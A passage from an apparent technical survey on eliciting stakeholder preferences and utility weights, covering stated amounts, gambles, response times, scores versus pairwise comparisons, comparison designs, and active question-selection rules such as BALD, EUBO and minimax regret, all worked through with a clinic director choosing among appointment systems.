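(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

over all the pairs. A medical correction worth 100 then counts for far more than two improvements in style worth 0.2 each, whereas simple counting would favour the two improvements in style.

A model trained on the stated amounts had 56% lower squared error on held-out judgements than one trained only on choices. This shows that the amounts contain a consistent signal that the choices lacked. But the test measured how well each model predicted stated amounts, which only the first model had trained on, so it doesn't show that the amounts reflect how much people care. Labellers also agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

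A more convincing experiment used whole-model comparisons as the standard. Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask labellers which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, which add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct when the labeller had no preference. The result supports asking for amounts when comparing whole packages is impractical, but it relies on people being able to compare packages that are small enough.

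In a fuller test on a small language model, Mistral-7B, the model favoured the better answer about equally often whether it was trained with amounts (51.6%) or without them (51.1%). Weighting each case by its stated value raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Training with amounts did worse when the answers differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%), as expected if it concentrated on the cases that labellers considered important.

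For the clinic, the analyst could ask how much more money B would have to save to be as good as C. If the savings scale runs from £0 to £100,000, the answer under the director's weights is £30,000, because raising B's savings from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to its utility. A would have to save £10,000 more to match B, so the two amounts have the same three-to-one ratio as the utility gaps.

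This works only if every pound has the same value to her. If the first £50,000 of savings would keep the clinic open and the rest would pay for new furniture, equal amounts of money don't add equal amounts of utility. Whitfill and Slocum assume that money has constant value, which is more plausible for small payments than for a clinic's budget. Their labellers didn't pay anything, although Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments usually give fairly similar results. Compatibility may also inflate the weight she puts on savings, since she answers in money.

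### Choosing between gambles

Gambles avoid the need for a currency. The analyst offers the director a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and D otherwise, and varies p until she finds them equally good. If she values gambles at their average utility, then at that point

u(B) = p × u(C) + (1 − p) × u(D)

Her utilities for B, C and D are 0.64, 0.70 and 0.48, so this happens at p = 0.73, and B lies 73% of the way from D to C. The same method places A 64% of the way. The gap between C and B is therefore 27 points and the gap between B and A is 9, again a ratio of three to one. Skalse and colleagues note that preferences over gambles determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

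Researchers also use gambles to find the shape of a single metric's curve. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, approximate the curve with straight segments and describe its shape with a list of increments. Each choice between two gambles rules out some possible lists. They prove that the remaining uncertainty shrinks at a steady rate if the person follows expected utility theory and never makes a mistake.

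Real people do neither reliably. Many give extra weight to certainty. A director who does this might require an 85% chance of C before giving up a certain B, and the analyst would conclude that B was closer to C than it really is. Even if she follows the theory perfectly, her answers combine how much better she thinks C is with how she feels about risk. That combination is right for deciding about the supplier's uncertain system, but it is less clear that it measures how much better one certain outcome is than another.

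### Asking how strong the preference is

The analyst could also let the director answer "C, strongly" or "C, slightly". *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models such a graded answer as a report of whether the utility gap exceeds a fixed threshold, and argues that people often find a graded answer easier to give than a number. With a threshold of 0.05, the director would prefer C to B strongly (a gap of 0.06) and B to A slightly (a gap of 0.02). These answers show that the first gap is larger, but not that it is three times as large. Even this ranking of the gaps requires "strongly" to mean the same thing each time, and her threshold could easily drift over a long questionnaire.

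The analyst can ask the director more directly whether moving from B to C would be a bigger improvement than moving from A to B. In *On the notion of measurable utility*, Caldini (2023) builds a cardinal utility function from axioms about people who can rank differences as well as options, an approach that goes back to the economist Ragnar Frisch in 1926. Enough such rankings, over a rich enough set of options, determine utility except for its zero point and unit. But no ordinary choice corresponds to a ranking of differences, so the analyst has to trust the director's introspection.

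### How long the choice takes

People usually take longer to choose between options that are close in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to deal with lopsided noise. They assume that each answer is faster when the momentary difference between the options is larger. In the earlier example, suppose the director takes 12 seconds when x seems better by 1 unit and 3 seconds when it seems worse by 4. Within the first 5 seconds, she would pick y on 30% of days and x on none.

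That pattern is a reason not to trust the overall majority for x. According to their theorem, whatever the shape of the noise, x has at least as high a mean utility as y if, within every possible time limit, she picked x at least as often as y. The condition fails in the example because her occasional choices of y were fast, so the analyst draws no conclusion about which system is better. If those choices had been slow, the condition would have held.

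If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two gaps is larger. Suppose the director picks x over y 80% of the time. The momentary difference is then below zero on 20% of occasions, so by symmetry it is above twice its average on another 20%. Those occasions produce the fastest quarter of her choices of x, so the longest response time in that quarter corresponds to twice the average difference. The analyst can work out the equivalent time for another pair, and the pair with the shorter time has the larger gap. However, the director must answer the same question many times, and if she remembers her last answer, she will give the next one quickly for that reason rather than because the gap is large.

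*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated questions by comparing response times across different pairs. The method groups each person's answers, ranks the pairs in each group from fastest to slowest, and trains a reward model to give larger utility gaps to pairs answered faster. It uses only the order of the times within a group, so it doesn't matter that some people are slower than others. When a group has only one pair, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

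In simulations, where response times depended on utility gaps, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. It did poorly with real response times, which Kaufmann and colleagues took from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The researchers suspect that these times were uninformative because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge separate qualities and justify their choices. Ranking pairs by whether workers had called their preference clear or slight raised the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Ranking them by how much four workers agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

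A clinic with one director has no other annotators whose agreement the analyst could measure. The closest substitute is to repeat some pairs and check whether she chooses the same way, but using her consistency to estimate how much better one system is requires the same assumptions about noise as before. Her response times would be easy to record, but they include the time she needs to read six numbers, and she would answer quickly when one system dominates another, even if it is only slightly better. If the analyst needs to know how much better one system is because some might not perform as promised, it makes more sense to include a few gambles among her questions, since those are the decisions she will face.

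## How many comparisons are needed, and when would scores need fewer?

Every question takes some of the director's time, so the analyst has to decide how many to ask and whether to ask for comparisons or scores. A score from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits, but part of that is noise, and the number of answers needed depends on how much. A comparison carries at most one bit, and most carry less. If the analyst already expects the director to pick C over D 90% of the time, her answer carries 0.47 bits on average.

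### Error per answer

Shah and colleagues worked out how fast the error falls with more answers, both for scores and for comparisons. Suppose there are d items and n answers, and people score every item equally often or compare every pair equally often. A score is the item's true utility plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison follows Thurstone's Case V, where the noise in the difference between the two items has standard deviation σ_o. The error is the average squared gap between an item's estimated and true utility, using the best possible estimation method on the least favourable set of utilities.

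With scores,

error = dσ_c²/n

because each item gets n/d scores, and averaging them divides the noise variance by n/d. With comparisons, once n is large enough,

0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n ≤ error ≤ (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n

The errors from comparisons and from scores are both proportional to d/n, where d is the number of items and n is the number of answers. Twice as many items therefore require twice as many answers for the same error in either format. Comparisons give the lower error if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, regardless of how many items or answers there are.

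The factor κ depends on how lopsided the pairs can be:

κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o))

B is the furthest that any item's utility can be from the average, so the largest possible gap between two items is 2B. κ is the chance that the better item wins in a pair with that gap, multiplied by the chance that it loses. It approaches 0.25 when all the items have nearly equal utility, and zero when some results are nearly certain.

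Answers about lopsided pairs give little information because the analyst infers the size of a gap from how often the worse item wins, and in these pairs it almost never does. Under Thurstone's model, the better item wins 98% of the time if the gap is twice σ_o. An answer about that pair gives about a fifth as much information about the gap as an answer about an even pair. If the gap is three times σ_o, it gives about 1/44 as much.

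The constants 0.0008 and 5 are too far apart to give an exact threshold. The utilities of the four appointment systems average 0.61, and D is furthest from that at 0.48, so B is 0.13. If σ_o is 0.17, κ is 0.059. The theorem then guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when σ_c is above 6.4, and for scores only when σ_c is below 0.0012, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1. Any real director's σ_c would fall between these values. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extended the theory to a wider class of models but left the exact boundary open.

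When there are many items with similar utilities, a standard large-sample calculation gives a more precise answer. The error with comparisons is then about 0.79dσ_o²/n, so comparisons are better if σ_o is less than about 1.13σ_c. If the director compared two systems by silently scoring each and subtracting, σ_o would be 1.41σ_c, and the analyst should ask for scores. Comparisons are worth asking for only if seeing both systems together cancels enough noise to bring σ_o below the 1.13σ_c threshold.

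### Measuring the noise in a pilot

Shah and colleagues advise first asking a few questions with known answers in each format to estimate both noise levels. Questions about the director's preferences have no known answers, but the analyst can repeat questions instead. Suppose her two scores for the same system typically differ by 14 points out of 100. A difference between two scores has √2 times the noise of one score, so σ_c is about 10 points. Suppose she also picks the better of two systems 69% of the time when their average scores are 5 points apart. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69, σ_o is also about 10 points. These roughly equal noise levels slightly favour comparisons.

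The pilot should also record how long each answer takes, because n is only the number of answers. If a comparison took her twice as long as a score, she could give only half as many comparisons as scores in the same time. That would double the error from comparing and make scores the better choice.

Shah and colleagues' refit of their own data, described earlier, agrees with the theory. Scores had the lower squared error only for spelling mistakes, where the two formats were about equally noisy. But the 2015 paper adds margins of error, which overlap for both spelling and piano notes, so comparisons are clearly better on this measure only for city distances. Their advantage in recovering the order of the items is more reliable. Even for spelling, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.277 with comparisons and 0.129 with scores, so an analyst who needs only a ranking has more reason to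 use comparisons.

There is some reason to doubt the result for distances. In the 2014 paper, people's distance estimates put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, but Shah and colleagues give 20% in the 2015 paper while leaving the refitted results unchanged. In those results, the ranking from five people's estimates had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.085 with the true ranking, so it ordered about 54% of pairs correctly. That is consistent with the old error figure of 46% but hard to reconcile with 20%. In the 2015 figures, scores also did slightly better than comparisons for taglines, with 42% disagreement against 44%. Comparisons therefore probably improve on scores by less per answer than it appeared from the 2014 figures.

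### When scores need fewer answers

Scores are most efficient when a rough sorting is enough. Suppose the director has 64 bundles. Ranking them completely takes at least 296 comparisons even if she never makes a mistake, because 64 items have about 2²⁹⁶ possible orders and each answer at best halves the number that remain. Scoring them takes 64 answers. A ten-point scale leaves an average of about six bundles at each level, but the scores may still be enough to discard most of the bundles.

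The theorem above treats a score as a continuous number, but real rating scales have a limited number of levels. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that a fine-grained ranking requires more of these ratings than comparisons, even without noise.

This suggests scoring everything once and then comparing only the leading candidates. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that once the top contenders are fairly clear, comparisons can be far more effective than ratings at ordering them. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, found that for a fixed budget, a mix of ratings and comparisons was more accurate than either alone in a setting where accuracy matters most for the top items and an algorithm directs the comparisons towards them. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality,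 so both kinds of answer fit into one likelihood.

According to *When Less Is More* (2025), reducing graded comparisons, such as "much better" and "slightly better", to plain wins and losses can significantly improve the estimated ranking.

### Which items to compare with which

Suppose the director compares A only with B, and C only with D. However often she answers, the analyst can't tell whether C is better than A, because raising the utilities of C and D by the same amount changes none of the predicted answers. If each item is a point and each compared pair is a line, the lines have to join all the points into a single network. Shah and colleagues had to leave the age-guessing task out of their refit because its pairs didn't do this.

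Among connected designs, the error depends strongly on the design's shape. Shah and colleagues derived how the total squared error over all d items grows when the answers are spread evenly over the chosen pairs.

| Design | Pairs compared | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair | d²/n |
| Star | One central item with each of the others | d²/n |
| Expander | Each item with a few others, with no bottlenecks | d²/n |
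| Path | Each item with the next in a line | At least d³/n |
| Barbell | Every pair within each half, and one pair between the halves | At least d³/n |

A path does badly because errors add up along it. With 20 items, the analyst can estimate the gap between the two ends only by adding 19 noisy gaps. In a star, any two outer items are two steps apart. For the same number of answers, the estimated gap between the ends of the path has 9.5 times the variance of the estimated gap between two outer items of the star. In a barbell with 20 items, only one of the 91 pairs links the two halves, so about 1% of the answers compare them.

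The general bound on the total error is a constant times σ_o²d/(nλ₂), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix that records the share of answers each pair received. λ₂ is small when only a few links connect large parts of the design. It can't be larger than 2/(d − 1), so no design can improve on an error of order d²/n.

In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Shah and colleagues randomly assigned 140 workers to five designs for each of three tasks. Broadly as predicted, the complete design did best and the path worst. But a complete design for 20 items has 190 pairs, while an expander that compares each item with four others has 40, so the expander is more practical when few answers are available. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) also identify connectivity as one of two factors, along with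 the margin between the options, that determine how much data a Bradley-Terry fit needs.

### From items to weights

If the director's utility is linear, every answer gives information about the same few weights. With m metrics, only m − 1 weights are free, because the weights add up to 1. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) cites a result that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the squared error in the weights after n answers is proportional to roughly m/n, with error measured only along the directions in which the compared bundles differed. The error depends on the number of metrics rather than the number of items, so a hundred appointment systems need no more answers than four systems do.

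Without noise, the error can fall much faster. For three metrics, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer rules out the part on one side of a straight line. At best, an answer halves what remains. Suppose the analyst wants an estimate within a Euclidean distance of ε = 0.05 from the true weights. Each sequence of answers leads to one estimate, which is close enough only if the true weights lie within a circle of radius 0.05 around it. Covering the triangle takes at least 111 such circles. Six two-way answers have only 64 possible sequences, so the analyst needs at least seven questions.

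Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of questions Q must be at least on the order of m log(1/ε). The number of estimates needed to cover all possible weights grows like (1/ε)^(m−1), while Q answers have at most 3^Q possible sequences, counting "too close to call" as a third option. Doubling the precision adds a fixed number of questions for each free weight when answers are noise-free, but takes four times as many answers when they are noisy.

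### Predicting choices without learning the weights

That minimum assumes that the analyst can choose the questions. Ge and colleagues also studied what happens when the pairs arrive at random from some fixed source. If the director's answers are free of noise, a number of answers proportional to

(m + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough to predict her choices on new pairs from the same source, with an error rate of at most ε and a probability of at least 1 − δ. Yet they also prove that, for some sources, no amount of such data will reveal the weights.

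Their example is a source of pairs in which one bundle is always better on every metric. The director always picks that bundle, as anyone would, so the analyst can predict all her answers and still learn nothing about her weights. Both results hold because the predictions are tested on the same kind of pair used for fitting, and the weights matter only for other kinds.

The same thing can happen when every question involves a trade-off. Suppose the two systems in each pair always have the same result on urgent cases. The answers then depend only on the ratio of the speed weight to the savings weight, so weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.65, 0.10) predict the same choices. But C is the best of the four systems under the first set of weights, and B is under the second. Held-out comparisons from the same source would not reveal the problem.

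The weights become learnable if the analyst can invent the bundles. Ge and colleagues give a procedure that builds each pair so that the answer roughly halves the remaining range of weights, one dimension at a time. For m metrics, it takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions, which is close to the minimum. That is about ten for three metrics and ε = 0.05. In a simulation with six metrics by Zilberstein and colleagues, random pairs had not reached the target accuracy after 250 noise-free answers, and every method that chose its pairs did substantially better.

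Noise makes both tasks harder. If a source supplies only near-ties, every answer is nearly random, and Ge and colleagues show that the number of answers needed for accurate prediction can grow exponentially with 1/ε. Prediction can be efficient if the pairs are varied enough that near-ties are rare. For chosen pairs, they repeat each question and take the majority answer. The number of answers needed then grows with 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer when the utility gap is ε/√(m − 1). For a Bradley-Terry director with σ = 0.1, three metrics and ε = 0.05, p₀ is only 0.59 and the factor is about 130. She could therefore have to give hundreds of answers instead of ten, and she would probably remember her earlier replies to the repeated questions.

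Noise of a known form can also add information, as it did for the sizes of utility gaps. A noise-free choice of A over the dominated bundle (0.7, 0.4, 0.3) reveals nothing about the weights, but under Bradley-Terry the frequency of that choice would reveal 0.1w₁ + 0.2w₃. But the assumed noise is least trustworthy for pairs like this one, because the dominance is so easy to see.

### What if utility is not linear?

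Zilberstein and colleagues' result about arbitrary utilities shows how many comparisons the linear assumption saves. Consider the bundles that do equally well on exactly half of the metrics and score zero on the rest. None of them dominates another, so if the analyst assumes only that utility never falls as a metric improves, a stakeholder might approve of any selection of these bundles, and learning her view of one doesn't help predict her view of the others. In the proof, two stakeholders each approve of one selection, and the outcome with the highest total utility is a bundle they both approve of, if there is one. Finding it can take a number of bits proportional to the number of bundles, which is 20 for six metrics but 184,756 for twenty. A comparison provides at most 1.6 bits, even when ties are allowed, so the number of comparisons needed can also grow exponentially with the number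 of metrics.

This is a worst case that assumes contrived all-or-nothing utilities and requires finding the exact best outcome. It doesn't show that we should assume utility is linear. An additive function with five straight segments per metric has about five times as many unknowns as a linear one, which is still manageable.

Collecting more answers will not correct a wrong assumption about the form of the utility function. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit approaches the function of the assumed form that best matches the true choice probabilities, counting each pair in proportion to how often people compared it. If the director's utility is curved, the fitted weights will depend on which questions the analyst asked. Those questions should therefore resemble the decisions the director will face.

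### How much accuracy is enough?

Let w be the director's true weights and ŵ the learned ones, and suppose they are within ε of each other. If a bundle x has length at most 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared metrics), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error in its utility:

|ŵ·x − w·x| ≤ ‖ŵ − w‖ × ‖x‖ ≤ ε

Now let x* be the bundle that is truly best and x̂ the one that is best under the learned weights. Applying the limit to each of them gives

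w·x̂ ≥ ŵ·x̂ − ε ≥ ŵ·x* − ε ≥ w·x* − 2ε

where the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest learned utility. Choosing by the learned weights therefore costs the director at most 2ε of true utility, however many bundles there are.

The clinic's bundles have lengths slightly above 1, up to 1.19 for B, so the limit becomes about 2.4ε, or 0.12 when ε is 0.05. The actual loss is usually much smaller, because errors in the weights affect similar bundles in similar ways. C and B differ by (0.4, −0.2, −0.4), which has a length of 0.6, so the weights must be wrong by at least 0.1 to reverse a utility gap of 0.06. In the earlier worked fit, one changed answer moved the estimate to (0.43, 0.29, 0.28), 0.11 from the truth, and eliminated C's lead over B. An ε just below 0.1 is therefore enough to choose among these four systems, and reaching it would take about eight well-chosen questions if the director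 made no mistakes.

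## Which pair should be asked next?

The analyst learns little from some questions. The director will pick A over the dominated bundle (0.7, 0.4, 0.3) whatever her weights are. The bundle (0.82, 0.38, 0.5) is slightly faster than A and slightly worse on urgent cases, but the two utilities differ by only 0.004, so her choice between them would be nearly random. The analyst wants questions whose answers he can't predict but the director can give with some confidence. Researchers have proposed several rules for finding them, partly because some want to learn the weights and others only want to find a good bundle.

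### Cutting the space of weights

At best, an error-free answer halves the triangle of possible weights. A cutting-plane method aims for this by repeating three steps:

1. Find the centre of the region of weights that fit all the answers so far.
2. Build two bundles that would tie under the weights at that centre.
3. Ask the director which is better, and discard the weights that contradict her answer.

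The centre starts at equal weights, so the analyst could offer (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) against (0.3, 0.7, 0.5). The director picks the faster one, so speed must have more weight than urgent cases. This leaves half of the triangle, with its centre at (0.50, 0.17, 0.33). This half is long and narrow, stretching from all the weight on speed to all the weight on savings, so the next line should run across it. The analyst can draw such a line by offering (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) against (0.4, 0.4, 0.7). The director picks the first, which limits the weight on savings to less than a third and leaves 28% of the original triangle.

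Marketing researchers have used a version of this, the polyhedral method, since the early 2000s. Wei and colleagues write that neither bundle may dominate the other, both answers should be about equally likely, and the cut should run across the longest direction of the region. Zilberstein and colleagues use such cuts in the first phase of a hybrid algorithm, which they tried on real participants. They note that nobody can predict how many cuts a given accuracy will take, although the width of the final region shows how wrong the weights could still be.

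One obstacle to such a guarantee is that successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which narrows the region without shortening it much. In 2026, Wei and colleagues avoided this by choosing the cuts first and then constructing a pair of bundles to match each one. They find the smallest ball that contains the region and make cuts through its centre at right angles to each other. They prove that each round of cuts shortens the region by at least a fixed proportion. In numerical experiments with linear utilities, the method converged about as well as the original, so its main advance there is the guarantee.

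The guarantee assumes that the stakeholder never makes a mistake, because a single wrong answer permanently discards her true weights. Zilberstein and colleagues reduce this risk by moving each cut back by a margin δ. If δ is 0.05 and the director picks C over B, the analyst discards only the weights under which B would be better by more than 0.05.

### Minimax regret

If the director only has to choose among four systems, the analyst may not need to know her weights very accurately. Minimax regret is a criterion based on how much she could lose by choosing each system. *RIGA* (2023) sets it out in steps. The first is the most that she could lose by taking x instead of x′, given the weights that are still possible:

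R(x, x′) = max over w of [u_w(x′) − u_w(x)]

The maximum regret of x is the largest of these losses over all alternatives x′. The recommended option is the one with the smallest maximum regret, and the analyst keeps asking questions until that value falls below a chosen tolerance.

| System | Maximum regret before any answers | After she picks C over B | After she also picks C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
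| A | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Before the director answers any questions, B is the cautious choice. It would lose the most to C, if only speed mattered, so a natural first question is whether she prefers B or C. She picks C, whose maximum regret falls to 0.10. A and D could both still beat C, but she would lose more by missing A, so the analyst next asks her to compare A and C. She picks C again, which also rules out every set of weights under which D would win, so C's maximum regret falls to zero. After two answers, the analyst knows that C is the best system, although the weight on speed could still be anything from a third to 1. With a tolerance of 0.10, the analyst could have stopped after one answer. Learning the weights accurately enough to be sure of the same choice took about eight answers.

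However, the proof again assumes error-free answers, and a director with σ = 0.1 would get both of these right only about 45% of the time. The criterion also ignores how plausible each set of weights is. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes it as a rule for "strict uncertainty", where the analyst has no probabilities. A related rule maximises the worst-case utility instead. In synthetic tests, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) found that each rule did better than the other on the measure it optimises, and regret was harder to compute.

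### Information gain

An analyst who expects mistakes needs probabilities. Suppose he thinks the director's weights are equally likely to be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and that she follows the Bradley-Terry model with σ = 0.1. He could look for the question that is expected to reduce his uncertainty about the weights the most. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed that he can calculate this from the answers alone:

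information = H[answer] − average over w of H[answer given w]

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is how unsure he is of her answer. The second is the part of that uncertainty due to noise in her answers, which would remain even if he knew her weights. Houlsby and colleagues called the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) because it favours questions on which each plausible set of weights gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict.

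For C against D, the analyst's uncertainty about the answer is 0.98 bits. Knowing the weights would reduce it to 0.66 bits on average, so the answer should provide 0.32 bits of information about the weights. For the near-tie between A and (0.82, 0.38, 0.5), the uncertainty is almost exactly 1 bit with or without knowing the weights, so the answer would provide almost no information about them. A rule based only on the analyst's uncertainty about the answer would still rank this question first. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations of that failure, in which a method repeatedly asked about the noisiest cases. Comparing the dominated bundle with A should provide only about 0.01 bits.

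Finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable in general, so BALD chooses one question at a time. Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that this can be close to optimal. A more serious limitation is that BALD scores all information about the weights equally, even information that couldn't affect which bundle the director should choose.

### Expected utility of the best option

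Lin and colleagues proposed a rule that concentrates on the choice. The expected utility of the best option, or EUBO, is

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max(g(y₁), g(y₂))]

where g is the unknown utility function and the average is over the functions that are still plausible. The analyst asks about the pair with the highest value. This favours bundles that are both probably good, especially if each would be best under different weights.

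| Pair | Information gain (bits) | EUBO |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.32 | 0.660 |
| A and D | 0.19 | 0.625 |
| B and D | 0.16 | 0.670 |
| A and B | 0.16 | 0.670 |
| B and C | 0.15 | 0.675 |
| A and C | 0.14 | 0.630 |

BALD would select the pair C and D, while EUBO would select B and C. Without any answers, the analyst would recommend B, whose average utility over the four sets of weights is 0.655. An error-free answer about B and C would raise the average utility of his recommendation to 0.675, and no other single question would raise it more.

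Lin and colleagues prove that this holds in general when answers are free of error. After asking about a pair, the analyst can always recommend the bundle that the director picked, which on average gives her the EUBO of that pair. With any other question, the analyst would recommend some bundle r₁ after one answer and some bundle r₂ after the other. On average, the director does no better with these recommendations than if she chose between r₁ and r₂ herself, which would give her the EUBO of r₁ and r₂. So no question is worth more than the highest EUBO, and asking about the pair with the highest EUBO achieves that value.

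The guarantee is weaker when answers are noisy. If the noise in each utility has standard deviation λ, the chosen question may fall short of the best error-free one by up to 0.43λ. The director's noise corresponds to a λ of about 0.12, so the shortfall could be about 0.05, which is more than the 0.02 that the question could gain in the example.

Looking only one question ahead can also miss useful questions. With σ = 0.1, no single answer about any of the six pairs would change the analyst's recommendation from B, so a rule that correctly valued each question by its immediate effect would give all six a value of zero. But if the director picked C over B twice, with independent errors, the recommendation would change to C. EUBO still ranks the pairs here because its formula leaves out the noise.

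Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extended the rule in *qEUBO*. They showed that, under certain regularity conditions, the expected loss from choosing the apparently best option shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows. They also showed that this loss may not shrink to zero under expected improvement, a popular rule that favours options likely to beat the current best.

### Questions and experiments in turn

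So far the analyst has known what each system delivers. Suppose instead that the clinic can vary the number of same-day slots, the opening hours and the timing of reminders, and must run a trial for a month to measure speed, urgent cases and savings. Lin and colleagues designed Bayesian optimization with preference exploration for problems like this. It uses two Gaussian processes, one to predict the metrics from the design and one to predict utility from the metrics. The system works as follows:

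1. The clinic tries an initial batch of designs, and the first model learns from the results.
2. The analyst draws one plausible version of the relationship between designs and metrics from that model. This gives a set of bundles that may be achievable.
3. He finds the two bundles in this set with the highest EUBO, asks the director to compare them, and updates the utility model. He then draws a new version and repeats.
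4. After a round of questions, both models help to choose the next designs, favouring those expected to improve most on the best so far.
5. After the last round, the director picks from the designs that the clinic has tried.

Because the models are separate, the director can answer many questions in one sitting without waiting for a trial to finish. The bundles she compares can be hypothetical.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on simulated problems with up to nine metrics, including the design of a car cab. The stakeholders were also simulated and picked the worse bundle 10% of the time. They answered 25 questions in each of three rounds. EUBO questions about plausibly achievable bundles consistently led to the best designs, apart from those found by a method that knew the true utility function. BALD was a close second when it was also limited to achievable bundles.

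Asking about the whole range of each metric generally worked less well, even though Lin and colleagues drew that range as tightly as possible around the achievable bundles. In the clinic, fast access may always cost money, so no design comes close to (1, 1, 1). A flexible model trained on comparisons near that point learns about a part of the utility function that the director will never need.

That argument is weaker if utility is linear, because every answer then gives information about the same few weights. Zilberstein and colleagues ask about hypothetical bundles so that the learned utility function will still apply if the set of feasible policies changes. The case for asking about achievable bundles is therefore strongest when the utility model is flexible and the utility function will be used for only one decision.

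Timing mattered less. Asking all 75 questions in one session, after the first batch of experiments, gave results that were not statistically different from spreading them over three rounds. A single session would suit a busy director. But a constant 10% error rate may overstate EUBO's performance, because EUBO tends to offer two good bundles, and people find close choices harder. Lin and colleagues, however, reported similar results when errors depended on the utility gap.

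### Successors to the 2022 system

Wang and colleagues, whose monotone neural networks outperformed the Gaussian process for utility, made simulated errors more likely when two bundles had similar utilities. They also changed EUBO, calculating it as if the two bundles' utilities were independent. This generally helped when answers were noisy, perhaps because the networks learn false connections between bundles from the director's mistakes.

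Wang and colleagues let stakeholders compare only observed bundles because people may be disappointed to learn that an option they liked doesn't exist. This precaution is sensible with a real director, but tests with simulated stakeholders can't measure how much it matters.

Sometimes the metrics are quick to calculate and the hard part is choosing from a long list of good options. *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) uses EUBO for this, asking 50 questions after an initial random set, on problems with up to nine metrics. It compares searching a Pareto set computed in advance with searching all the designs while asking questions. The precomputed set worked better with three metrics. With six or nine, it often gave good results early but stopped improving because it was too coarse, and searching all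 the designs did better.

Their method ends by offering a menu of bundles, chosen to maximise the expected utility of the best bundle on the menu. For a menu of two, this is the EUBO formula. Larger menus helped most when the stakeholder had answered few questions or made many mistakes. The stakeholders were simulated here too, and in the main tests they made no errors. At the clinic, the analyst could use the same idea by showing the director both B and C if her answers had left them close in estimated utility.

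### When to stop asking

Most of these experiments used a number of questions fixed in advance. A director who clearly prefers one system needs fewer questions than one who is undecided between two, so it makes sense to stop when further answers are unlikely to improve the choice much.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, proposed a rule for this. It begins with just enough comparisons to link all the options, plus one. After that, each question compares the current leader with the highest-ranked option that it has not yet met, and the ranking is updated after every answer. The rule then estimates, for each rival j, the chance that the leader ℓ is worse by more than a tolerance of 5%, and adds up these chances:

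P(loss above 5%) ≤ Σ_j F(−(v_ℓ − v_j + 0.051)/(s√R_ℓj))

Here v is the logarithm of an option's estimated priority, s is the estimated noise, and F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t-distribution. R_ℓj is smaller when more comparisons link the two options, directly or through other options. The questions stop when the total falls to 10%, or when the stakeholder has answered two additional questions per option.

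In simulations with 11 or 15 options, this saved 11% to 36% of the additional comparisons, or 8% to 24% of all comparisons including the initial ones. The bound stopped only 28% to 70% of the runs, and the rest reached the limit. The loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of the runs that the bound stopped. This rate was close to the intended ceiling when answers were noisiest.

The saving is smaller than it sounds, because asking a fixed number of questions, similar to the rule's average, found the best option about as often. The rule's estimate of how risky it is to stop may be more useful. The answers were ratio judgements, such as "three times as good". A plain choice gives less information, so the percentages don't apply directly to the clinic. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested the rule on simulated answers and two published sets of judgements, not on people answering live.

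### Ranking several bundles

The director could also rank several bundles. If she has already put seven in order, an eighth can go in any of eight places, so her answer can give up to three bits of information, compared with one for a paired comparison. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tested ranking against a version of paired comparison in which the preferred bundle is next compared with a new one, in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. In simulations with five metrics, ranking led to better bundles after the same number of questions, and the advantage was larger when answers were noisy.

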